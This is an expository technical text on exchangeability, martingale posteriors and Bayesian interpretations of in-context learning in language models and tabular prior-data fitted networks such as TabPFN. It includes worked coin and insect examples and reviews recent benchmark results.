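When a network predicts one observation at a time, the product of its successive forecasts is the probability it gives to the whole sequence. The sequence is *exchangeable* if this probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. In the two-coin problem, where half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%, the exact forecaster gives "heads, heads, tails" a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.235 = 0.08. It gives "heads, tails, heads" the same probability, 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.08.

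By de Finetti's theorem, any exchangeable sequence that can continue forever has the same probabilities as a two-stage process that draws a task from some prior and then draws each observation independently from that task. A predictor whose predictions define such a sequence is therefore a Bayesian forecaster for some prior, even if nobody wrote that prior down. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, stress that the infinite sequence also determines the task, which for a coin is the long-run share of heads.

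An exchangeable sequence is guaranteed to be a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws only if it can continue forever. Suppose someone empties a bag that holds one red and one black ball. "Red, black" and "black, red" are equally likely, so the two draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, and any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws that can produce one red can also produce two.

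A network can ignore the order of its context and still not be exchangeable, because it can give different probabilities to the same outcomes in a different order. The coin networks that can't count had a best forecast of 0.87 after any number of straight heads. If such a network predicts 0.5 at the start and after one head and one tail, it gives "heads, heads, tails" a probability of 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.057 and "heads, tails, heads" a probability of 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.033. Ye and Namkoong call a one-layer transformer exchangeable because attention ignores order, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

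### The martingale property

Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*, which is easier to test. Suppose a network forecasts the next observation, draws a value from that forecast, adds it to the context and forecasts again. The simulated value contains no new information about the task, so the second forecast, averaged over many simulated values, should equal the first.

After one head, the exact two-coin forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.68. A simulated head (probability 0.68) raises the forecast to 0.765, and a simulated tail (probability 0.32) lowers it to 0.5. The average forecast is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, as required.

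The network that can't count fails the test. Its forecast of 0.87 stays at 0.87 after a simulated head and falls to 0.5 after a simulated tail, so its average forecast after the simulated flip drops to 0.82. The test therefore detects an error without using the exact forecast.

The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. For example, a forecaster might start with a 0.5 probability of heads, then move a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. When it simulates tosses from its own forecasts, heads come up as often as it predicts, so its forecast stays the same on average. But recent tosses count for more, so it predicts 0.495 after "heads, tails" and 0.505 after "tails, heads", while exchangeability would require the two predictions to be equal.

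*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that the property is still enough to define a hidden variable that serves as the task. The distribution of this variable given the context is called the *martingale posterior*, and it generalises the ordinary posterior. The steps of the forecaster that moves by tenths never get smaller, so a long simulation can settle only at 0 or 1. Its martingale posterior therefore implies that every coin has either two heads or two tails, which nobody would guess from a forecast of 0.505.

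### Tests on language models

A language model given examples in its prompt can continue the pattern without changing its weights, and several researchers had proposed that this is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* on older models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their motivating example is a clinical trial in which a model fills in the results of patients who haven't yet reported. If the model isn't exchangeable, its conclusion can depend on which missing patient it fills in first.

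In the coin experiment, each model received 50 tosses and generated many continuations. The researchers compared the drift in these continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior. With 25 simulated tosses, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 simulated tosses, more models fell outside it. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a task that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

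Another test measured how quickly the models' implied uncertainty about the coin shrank with more observed tosses. The uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' theorem requires in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the rate was closer to correct in Mistral and the largest GPT-3.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but the paper acknowledges that long continuations are a severe test. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each toss would do so in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations.

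A Bayesian forecaster with a broader prior can also fail. Suppose that before each toss there is a 10% chance that someone replaces the coin with a new one, whose bias toward heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. A forecaster who knows that the current coin has a bias of 0.8 should predict heads with probability 0.77 on the next toss and 0.74 on the one after. This drift is correct because the tosses aren't exchangeable. Most text isn't exchangeable either, so it is reasonable for a language model's predictions to allow for change.

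#### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction. They argue that a model can still be close to it in average log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the next observation. If the correct forecast is 0.5, for example, a model might predict 0.45 with the examples in one order and 0.55 in the other. The 0.10 difference is easy to detect, but either prediction raises expected log loss by only 0.005 nats.

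They prove that the average error over all orders divides into a shared part and a removable part, just as it does for several networks. They also prove that the average error limits how much order can matter. If the average error is 0.005 nats, the root-mean-square difference between the forecasts for two random orders is at most 0.1.

Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the forecasts of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, then measured the KL divergence of the resulting forecasts from the exact forecast after 256 observations. The table gives their figures converted to nats.

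| Data | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Four symbols | 0.027 | 0.015 |

These errors are small in absolute terms, but little uncertainty about the coin remains after 256 tosses. At that point, an exact forecaster is only about 0.002 nats worse than an oracle given the coin's bias. By a rough calculation, the smaller model predicted about as well as an exact forecaster given 30 of the 256 tosses, and the larger model about as well as one given 50.

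The models' forecasts were still closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, especially in short contexts. Raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared, a mistake the models avoid.

### Tests on networks trained across tasks

The martingale property is a fairer test for PFNs than for language models, because PFNs train on data designed as a set of exchangeable tasks, whereas language models learn from text that was not designed this way.

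In a 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues took 100 datasets from a PFN's training prior and extended each with the network's own samples. The standard deviation of the forecasts tended to shrink slightly over the first few steps, which they count as a violation, and then stabilised. The changes were small compared with the average standard deviation of 0.21.

A shrinking standard deviation violates the martingale property only if it belongs to the forecast pooled across simulations. The property fixes the average of the forecasts, but an exact forecaster's individual forecasts become narrower as simulated data accumulate. After the three insect specimens, one simulated specimen lowers the variance of the next forecast from 5.16 to 4.90. The mean of that forecast varies between simulations with a variance of 0.26, so the pooled forecast keeps its variance of 5.16. The paper's brief description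 doesn't make clear which standard deviation it plots.

The evidence on tabular models is clearer. *PFN-TS* (2026), which uses such networks to choose actions, notes that neither TabPFN nor TabICL satisfies the martingale property exactly. Nagler and Rügamer reached the same conclusion about TabPFN in 2025, so they used it only for the first forecast and then switched to a simpler updating rule that satisfies the property by construction.

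#### Networks that choose actions

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*. They studied transformers that read a history of actions and rewards from a set of slot machines and output a probability of choosing each machine. Earlier theory holds that, under ideal conditions, these networks act like Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and picks the best action for it. If they do, the action probabilities should have the martingale property when the network simulates its own future.

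The original network outputs only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two versions that also predict rewards and used them to generate 5,000 continuations from each starting history. The first version failed every test, and the second failed 78 of 80, even though its decisions earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling's on one family of problems.

The first version's failures are weak evidence, because a perfectly trained network would fail too. The network learns to predict the best action and the reward from that action. Suppose machine A pays half the time, and machine B pays either 90% or 10% of the time with equal probability. The network should give B a 0.5 chance of being best. When it simulates choosing B, it simulates the reward on the assumption that B is best, so B pays 90% of the time in the simulation. If the network treats this reward as ordinary evidence, the probability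 that B is best rises to 0.82 on average. Simulated choices of A leave it at 0.5, so the overall average is 0.66 when it should stay at 0.5.

The second version avoids this problem because it learns to predict the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling. Its failures are therefore better evidence against exact posterior sampling, but they don't show how large the deviations are, since 5,000 continuations are enough to detect very small ones. Each set of tests also started from a single history.

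Sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the original network and the first version so that order could not affect their output. Each still gave different outputs for histories that should have led to the same posterior, and the first version still failed every martingale test.

### Sampling the implied posterior

A single forecast reveals little about a posterior. After one head, the two-coin forecaster gives heads on the next flip a probability of 0.68, and so does someone who is certain that the coin's bias is 0.68. Their forecasts for longer sequences differ. The two-coin forecaster gives two more heads a probability of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the person who is certain of the bias.

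*Predictive Monte Carlo*, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in 2020, uses such longer sequences to recover the posterior. It works as follows.

1. Give the network the context and draw the next observation from its forecast.
2. Add that observation to the context, draw another, and continue until the sequence is long.
3. Compute the task's parameter from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
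4. Return to the original context and repeat the whole process many times.

Each repetition gives one draw from the implied posterior. If the exact two-coin forecaster starts from one head, about 80% of the long sequences end with a share of heads near 0.8, and the other 20% or so end with a share near 0.2. The percentages of sequences match the posterior probabilities of the two coins. Starting from an empty context gives draws from the implied prior.

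The method uses only the network's forecasts, but it needs many of them. Aswadi and colleagues tested it on a small transformer trained on coin tosses, with a uniform prior over the probability of heads. For a context of 5 heads and 27 tails, they generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each, which takes 450,000 forecasts. The resulting distribution closely followed the exact posterior, as did draws from an empty context with the uniform prior.

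Continuations that are too short make the posterior look too narrow. The exact posterior for this context has a standard deviation of 0.064. An exact forecaster's continuations of 450 tosses would give 0.062, but continuations of 32 tosses would give only 0.046, because half of every sequence would be the original 32 tosses, which are always the same.

#### When the samples are valid

The procedure always returns numbers, but they are draws from an implied posterior only if the network's forecasts converge as the continuation grows. Either exchangeability or the martingale property guarantees convergence, but trained networks satisfy neither exactly, so statisticians have looked for weaker conditions. One requires the average drift per step to shrink to zero, and another requires the sizes of all the drifts to have a finite sum.

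The two conditions can disagree, because a network can fail a condition about infinite sequences and still give useful samples from finite ones. Suppose a forecaster for coins with a uniform prior always overstates the probability of heads by 0.001. Each simulated toss then raises its estimate of the coin's bias, on average, by about 0.001 divided by the number of tosses so far. This drift shrinks to zero, but the total grows without limit, so in an endless simulation the share of heads would approach 1. Over 450 tosses, starting from 32, the total drift is only 0.003.

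Something similar may be true of TabPFN. *TabMGP* (2025) builds a martingale posterior from TabPFN's forecasts. According to Aswadi and colleagues, TabPFN departed from the shrinking-drift condition in that paper's tests. The posteriors were still stable, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In 2026, Fortini and colleagues tried to check whether TabPFN meets the finite-sum condition, but the result was inconclusive because the check needs so many simulations.

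Designers can also try to make a network closer to exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong compared shuffling the training data, adding a penalty for order effects, and changing which observations each position can attend to. Changing the attention pattern worked best and gave much more accurate posterior samples with 41 times fewer weights.

### Urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues then applied predictive Monte Carlo to three kinds of task that other researchers had studied by comparing forecasts. The first uses an urn with 12 colours in unknown proportions. The second is a regression with eight unknown coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25. The third uses a Markov chain with ten states and unknown transition probabilities.

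States of a Markov chain aren't exchangeable, because their order matters, but a related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman covers them. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and the number of moves between each pair of states, and every state keeps recurring, then the sequence behaves like a Markov chain whose transition probabilities were drawn once from a prior. The parameter in step 3 is then the table of observed transition frequencies.

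Before training each network, the researchers drew a fixed list of tasks from a broad distribution. This distribution was N(0, 1) for each regression coefficient and uniform over the possible probabilities for the other two families. Every training sequence was new, but its task always came from the list.

| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the list | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
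| Training sequence | 255 draws | 64 pairs | 1,024 states |
| Weights in the network | 118,000 | 3.5 million | 100,000 |
| Context in the test | 16 draws | 8 pairs | 8 states |
| Simulated continuation | 239 draws | 56 pairs | 400 states |

With short lists (eight urns, eight regressions or four chains), the implied prior matched the list. When the context came from a listed task, the implied posterior also matched the exact posterior for that list. The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a chain has 90 free parameters and an urn has only 11, while the two networks are about the same size.

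Aswadi and colleagues also tested contexts from tasks that weren't on the list. For urns and chains, the samples again followed the posterior for the list. For regression, the samples matched neither that posterior nor the one for the broad distribution. The researchers offer two explanations but can't decide between them. The network may really depart from both posteriors on unfamiliar contexts, or its forecasts may violate the conditions that make the samples valid.

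The length of the continuations may also contribute to the mismatch. In regression, the researchers estimate the coefficients from the completed sequence of 64 pairs, 8 of which come from the original context. If an exact forecaster for the list continues an unfamiliar context with 56 pairs from a listed task, the estimated coefficients will lie about an eighth of the way from the listed task's to the unfamiliar one's, and so match neither posterior. With a familiar context, all 64 pairs come from the same task, so this problem does not arise. The context makes up only 6% of the completed sequence for urns and 2% for chains, which would explain why the mismatch appeared only in regression. Estimating the coefficients from the simulated pairs alone would test this explanation.

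### Few training tasks or many

The optimal forecaster for a fixed list of training tasks considers only those tasks. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that when *task diversity*, the number of distinct training tasks, is high enough, transformers trained on linear regression instead predict as if tasks came from the broad distribution the list was drawn from. Their forecasts approach those of ridge regression, the Bayesian solution for normally distributed coefficients. The networks are therefore close to Bayesian, but for a prior other than their training prior.

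These networks output a single number and were trained on squared error, so the comparison was between average predictions, which can be close even when the priors are very different. Suppose the list contains two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the broad distribution is uniform. After one head, the forecast is 0.68 under the list and 0.67 under the broad distribution. But the posterior under the list has all its probability on two biases, while the posterior under the broad distribution is spread over every bias between 0 and 1.

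Aswadi and colleagues found the same change in the implied posteriors for all three families. As they repeatedly doubled the length of the list, the posterior moved away from the one for the list and towards the one for the broad distribution. They don't give a number of tasks at which the change occurs. For urns, the change was visible in the posterior but not in the forecasts for the same 16-draw contexts. The implied prior is less informative here, because a long list drawn from the broad distribution is hard to tell apart from the distribution itself.

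#### A solution that appears and fades

For lists of intermediate length, the implied posterior also depends on how long the network is trained. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that regression transformers first approximate the broad solution and later specialise to the list. Aswadi and colleagues call this *transient generalisation* and reproduced it in the implied posteriors, using lists of 32 regressions, 32 urns and 8 Markov chains. They trained for 150,000 steps on regression and 100,000 on the others.

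The later shift towards the list lowers the training loss, because the training tasks are drawn from the list. Stopping training earlier would leave a network with a broader implied prior but a higher loss on listed tasks. The researchers chose the list lengths at which the effect was most pronounced, so these lengths aren't general thresholds. They also trained only one network for each length, so the experiments don't show how much the timing of the shift varies between runs.

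A PFN's simulator usually draws a new task for every dataset, so the network has no short list of tasks to learn. Both effects are more likely to matter when the training tasks come from a limited collection, such as a few hundred real datasets that the designer resamples many times.

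## Predictions on data the training prior does not cover

Even a network with no amortisation error is optimal only on average over its training prior. Real tasks come from some other distribution, which nobody knows exactly. On such tasks, the exact Bayesian prediction under the training prior may be poor, and the network may also approximate that prediction poorly.

### Wrong priors and unfamiliar contexts

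Suppose a forecaster believes that half of all coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, but the coin in use lands heads 60% of the time. The KL divergence from the real coin is 0.10 nats to the 80% coin and 0.38 nats to the 20% coin, so after many tosses the forecaster becomes almost certain that the coin is the 80% one. The forecaster then loses an average of 0.10 nats per toss relative to predicting with the true probability, and more data cannot reduce this loss because the prior gives no probability to a 60% coin.

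*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the exact Bayesian forecast converges as data grows to the forecast of the closest task the prior allows, measured by KL divergence from the true task. A wrong prior therefore does little harm if it includes a task close enough to the true one.

This theorem doesn't carry over to a trained network, because the training loss covers only contexts that the program generates. The two coins can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so a perfect network would match the exact forecaster on the 0.6 coin too, up to the longest context in training. If training contexts had at most 20 tosses, the loss doesn't determine the forecast after 500, which depends on the architecture and the weights that training happened to find. That forecast may be better than the Bayesian one, as it can be for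 transformers that generalise beyond a fixed list of training tasks, or worse.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested networks on inputs that were rare, but not impossible, under the training prior. The networks were trained on tasks with normally distributed features, and the test features were multiplied by 1.5, 2 or 3. At a factor of 3, half of all feature values are more than two standard deviations from the training mean, compared with 5% in training. The rule that produces the labels stayed the same, so the Bayesian forecast for the training prior was still the correct target, and MCMC could still approximate it. With 64 or more observations, the networks had a higher log loss than the MCMC reference, and the gap widened as the factor grew. With 4,096 observations, this gap was larger than the gap between the reference and an oracle that knew the task.

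### Dividing up the error on real tasks

Hülskamp and colleagues also divide a network's error in use into five terms. Let λ be the share of real tasks that the training prior can produce. (A familiar task with a longer context than any in training counts as one it can't produce.) The network's extra log loss compared with the oracle is

coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

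- *Coverage* is the average KL divergence from each real task to the closest task the prior allows.
- *Amortisation* is the network's amortisation error under the training prior.
- *Context* is the loss of an exact forecaster under the training prior, caused by having too few observations to identify the task.
- *Transport* is the cost of misplaced prior weight. It is positive if tasks on which the network does badly are more common in use than in training.
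- *Off-support* applies to tasks the prior can't produce. It is the network's log loss minus that of the closest task the prior allows.

Suppose that 90% of the coins in training have a 0.8 chance of heads and 10% have a 0.2 chance. Among the coins the network is later used on, 40% have a 0.8 chance, 40% have a 0.2 chance and 20% are fair. After one toss, a perfectly trained network gives the next toss a 0.78 probability of heads if the first was heads and 0.62 if it was tails.

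| Term | Contribution (nats) | Can it be negative? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.04 | No | A prior that includes fair coins |
| Amortisation | 0 | No | More or better training |
| Context | 0.05 | No | More tosses |
| Transport | 0.14 | Yes | A prior with more 0.2 coins |
| Off-support | −0.02 | Yes | No reliable method |
| Total | 0.21 | No | |

Most of the loss comes from transport, because 0.2 coins were rare in training and the network needs more than one toss to identify them. If every coin in use had a 0.8 chance of heads, transport would be −0.04 nats, since the network does better on those coins than on its average training task. The off-support term is negative because the coins in the prior closest to a fair coin have a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of heads, and after one toss the network's forecast still lies between the two.

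More pretraining is designed to reduce only the amortisation error, which is already zero here. It also changes the transport and off-support terms, since both depend on the network's weights. The training loss contains no information about real tasks, so more pretraining may increase or decrease these terms.

Nobody has measured how much of the error in real tabular models comes from the prior. Hülskamp and colleagues report that attempts to predict performance from how closely a synthetic prior's datasets resemble real ones have had limited success. They also found that separately trained networks disagree more on datasets with structure the prior doesn't generate. Disagreement can therefore be a warning sign, although networks that agree may share the same error.

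### More rows than in training

The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving when users gave it larger ones. Since Bayesian theory doesn't apply to the network at those sizes, Nagler treats it as a fixed formula that turns a dataset into a prediction. He splits its error into variance, which is how much the prediction changes between datasets drawn from the same task, and bias, which is the difference between the average prediction and the truth.

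Nagler simulated 500 datasets of each size from a single task. The task had five normally distributed features, and the probability of a positive label followed a sine wave in their sum. TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. Its squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off well above zero.

The variance falls because attention computes weighted averages. If the features are bounded, no row can have a weight much larger than 1/n, so replacing one row changes the forecast by an amount of that order. With n independent rows, the forecast's variance is therefore of order 1/n. Nagler proves this for a one-layer transformer with any weights, so this part of the improvement would occur even in an untrained network.

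Bias, however, does not necessarily shrink as rows are added. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.5 + x²/2, and a forecaster estimates it at x = 0 by averaging all labels within 0.3 of that point. The estimate converges to 0.515 instead of the true 0.5. Narrowing the window to 0.1 reduces the limit to 0.502 but leaves a third as many rows to average, which triples the variance. The bias goes to zero only if the window keeps shrinking as the data grow.

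Nagler proves that the bias can vanish across a rich set of tasks only if the prediction at a point eventually depends on nearby rows alone. Attention gives similar rows more influence, but distant rows always keep some influence when the network's parameters are fixed. Training can make the bias small at the dataset sizes it covers. This may be why the bias fell up to 1,000 rows, but there is no reason to expect it to keep falling beyond that.

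Users can impose locality themselves by giving the network only the rows nearest to the query. In Nagler's simulation, the bias then kept falling past 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly larger. *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) reports the same trade-off on two real datasets, Adult and Bank. Longer contexts reduced the variance while the bias levelled off, and nearest-neighbour contexts reduced the bias but raised the variance.

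Whether later models keep improving with more training rows depends on the model and the dataset. *Chunked TabPFN* (2025) tested the second version of TabPFN on 15 real datasets with more than the 10,000 rows it was built for. Its accuracy kept improving on seven, levelled off on seven and got slightly worse on one. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that recent models generally benefit from larger contexts, even when the test data differ from the training rows. The benefit varied greatly between models, and some stopped improving or got worse on certain datasets, including one of flight delays. A model may stop improving because of Nagler's bias or because only noise is left in its errors. Telling these apart requires a task whose true probabilities are known.

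### Bias in estimates of a single quantity

Analysts often want one number from a dataset, such as a population average or the average effect of a treatment. A network can learn to output a posterior for that number directly. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) shows that this posterior can converge slowly even if the prior includes the true task and the network is perfect.

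A survey might ask about weekly working hours in a population that is half young and half old, and get answers from 80% of the young people and 20% of the old. To estimate the overall average, a forecaster has to estimate the average for each age group, and with few old respondents, the prior strongly influences the estimate for that group. If that estimate is 2 hours too high, the overall estimate is 1 hour too high. With two groups, this error soon disappears as data accumulate. When the outcome depends on many variables in an unknown way, the prior's influence can fade much more slowly. The network never outputs the relation between age and hours, but errors in that relation still affect its posterior for the overall average.

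Statisticians have a standard correction. Let m(x) be the expected outcome for a person with characteristics x, e(x) the probability that this person answers, y the answer, and r = 1 for people who answered and 0 for the others. The corrected estimate is the sample average of

m(x) + r (y − m(x)) / e(x)

In the survey, old respondents' answers average 2 hours below the estimate for their group. Dividing −2 by 0.2 gives −10. Old respondents make up 10% of the sample, so the correction is −10 × 0.1 = −1 hour, which cancels the error.

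Melnychuk and colleagues build this correction into the training. The program has m and e for every simulated task, so it can train the network to predict the corrected estimate computed from the simulated data instead of the true average. It uses random weights in the sample average so that the network still learns a distribution rather than a single number.

When no data are missing, this *label correction* reduces to a randomly weighted average of the observations. A network trained this way on the insect problem would centre its estimate of the species mean on 14.33 cm, the average of the three specimens, instead of the posterior mean of 13.77 cm. Over the training prior, the specimen average has an expected squared error of 1.33, slightly worse than the posterior mean's 1.16. For an unusual species with a mean of 25 cm, its error is still 1.33, while the posterior mean's rises to 4.8.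 The correction therefore reduces average accuracy under the prior but limits the error on tasks that the prior makes unlikely.

The paper's other method, *prior correction*, instead changes the simulated tasks by shifting each one a random amount in the direction in which the quantity is hardest to estimate. For the insects, this widens the prior on the species mean. A shift with a standard deviation of 4 cm lowers the prior's share of the estimate from 13% to 5%.

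Melnychuk and colleagues prove that both methods remove the main source of slow convergence for perfect networks. They also trained small networks to estimate average treatment effects, with and without the corrections, and tested them on tasks chosen to be difficult. The corrected networks often did better on datasets with at least about 1,000 rows for five background variables, or about 2,000 for ten. In another test, all the networks moved further from the theoretically ideal posterior as the datasets grew, although the corrected ones stayed closer. The researchers take this as a sign that amortisation error and smaller terms in the theory still matter at these sizes.

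An earlier method in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) applies a similar correction after training. It works with existing networks but requires the user to model the probability of treatment as well as the outcome.

These results also show a drawback of broad priors. Melnychuk and colleagues tested three versions of TabPFN on tasks adapted from the first version's prior, which they assume the later priors also cover. With each newer version, the error shrank more slowly as the dataset grew. The test used only 24 tasks, and the versions differ in more than their priors. Still, the pattern fits the theory that a more varied prior reduces the coverage error but can leave more possibilities for the data to rule out.

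### TabPFN on real tables

TabPFN's prior is one of the random-graph programs that MCMC can't handle. In the version that Müller et al. (2025) describe, the graph is a *structural causal model*, in which each node's value depends on the values of the nodes that point to it. A node takes a weighted sum of those values, adds noise and applies a nonlinear function. The target is a randomly chosen node, so it may be a cause of some columns and an effect of others.

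Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a successor to TabPFN-3 with a similar prior. The new prior produces more tables with many columns, more categorical columns with many distinct values, and more *grouped* data, in which the test rows come from a group absent from the context, such as a new hospital.

These models do very well on real data. In September 2026, versions of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on all seven benchmarks in Prior Labs' report. On the 51 datasets of TabArena, the basic version was 84 Elo points ahead of Google's TabFM, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) report in *TabFM* that their network, also trained only on synthetic causal models, outperformed automated systems that spend hours fitting and combining models for each dataset.

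The remaining weaknesses appear mostly where real data differ from the synthetic training tables. BeyondArena, a benchmark of less tidy data, includes grouped tables, tables whose test rows come from a later period, and tables with up to a million rows. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but ensembles of conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset did better on all three types. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on grouped and later-period data, so size may explain part of the gap. TabFM was trained on tables with at most 16,384 rows and 100 columns, so on larger tables it must extrapolate or use a subset of the data.

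#### What benchmark scores measure

A network can score well on a benchmark without being close to the exact Bayesian forecast for its prior. Benchmarks measure total error, and the transport and off-support terms in that total can be negative, so they can offset a large amortisation error. A network can also match its Bayesian forecast exactly and still score badly, as the two-coin network does on fair coins.

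Developers also use real data to choose the prior and the network. Prior Labs adjusted TabPFN-3.5's prior towards types of table on which earlier models had done poorly. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that TabPFN's designers chose among saved versions of the network partly by their results on real datasets. This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but the model's scores then reflect these choices as well as the quality of the Bayesian approximation.

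Kong and colleagues kept TabFM's weights fixed and averaged its forecasts over 32 altered versions of each table, with reordered columns, rescaled values and added features. They then weighted these forecasts and adjusted the probabilities using held-out data. These steps raised TabFM's Elo rating by 69 points on classification and 134 on regression. The training prior and the weights did not change, so the original forecasts must have left room for improvement. It is unclear from the scores whether the shortfall came from amortisation error or from a mismatch between the prior and real tables.

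A further version used a language model to write data-processing code for each dataset, and improved on TabFM in 41 of 51 cases. For a dataset of aerofoil noise, for instance, the code computed the Reynolds number, a standard quantity in fluid dynamics. The synthetic prior lacks this knowledge of the subject, so even an exact Bayesian forecaster using that prior could have benefited from it.

### Learning from collected tasks

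Binz and colleagues argue that meta-learning works even when nobody can write down a prior or a likelihood. Training needs only samples, but TabPFN's designers still had to write the program that generates them. Researchers can avoid writing such a program by training on datasets they have collected. Müller and colleagues point out that neural processes usually learn this way. For example, researchers can train a neural process on images of handwritten digits without specifying a distribution over digits.

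The collection then takes the place of the prior. Suppose the biologist trains a network on measurements from museum drawers. Museums have tended to keep large insects, so the species means in the drawers follow N(14, 3²) instead of N(10, 3²). The network learns the typical length and the variation within species without being given a formula for either. But given one 8 cm specimen from a newly found species, it predicts 9.8 cm for the next, whereas the correct forecast is 8.6 cm. After 30 specimens, the two forecasts differ by only 0.06 cm. The choice of collection therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is also when a prior is most useful.

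Others can read a written prior and object to it. The assumptions in a collection of training datasets are harder to find because they depend on which datasets people happened to record and share.

Training on collected data also complicates evaluation. Müller and colleagues note that synthetic training data can't include the test datasets, whereas a large collection of real datasets may. Developers who adjust a synthetic prior after looking at benchmark results can still fit it to the benchmark indirectly. Collected data also come without a known prior, so researchers can measure the network's total error on held-out tasks but not its amortisation error.

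Some tabular models are trained on both synthetic and real tasks. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-2.5 on synthetic tasks alone, then continued training it on real datasets to produce Real-TabPFN-2.5. In Kong and colleagues' comparison on TabArena classification, Real-TabPFN-2.5 had an Elo rating of 1536, while the later TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic tasks, reached 1642. A model can therefore get strong results on real tables without training on real tasks. The comparison doesn't show which source of tasks gives the better prior, because TabPFN-3 is also a larger network.
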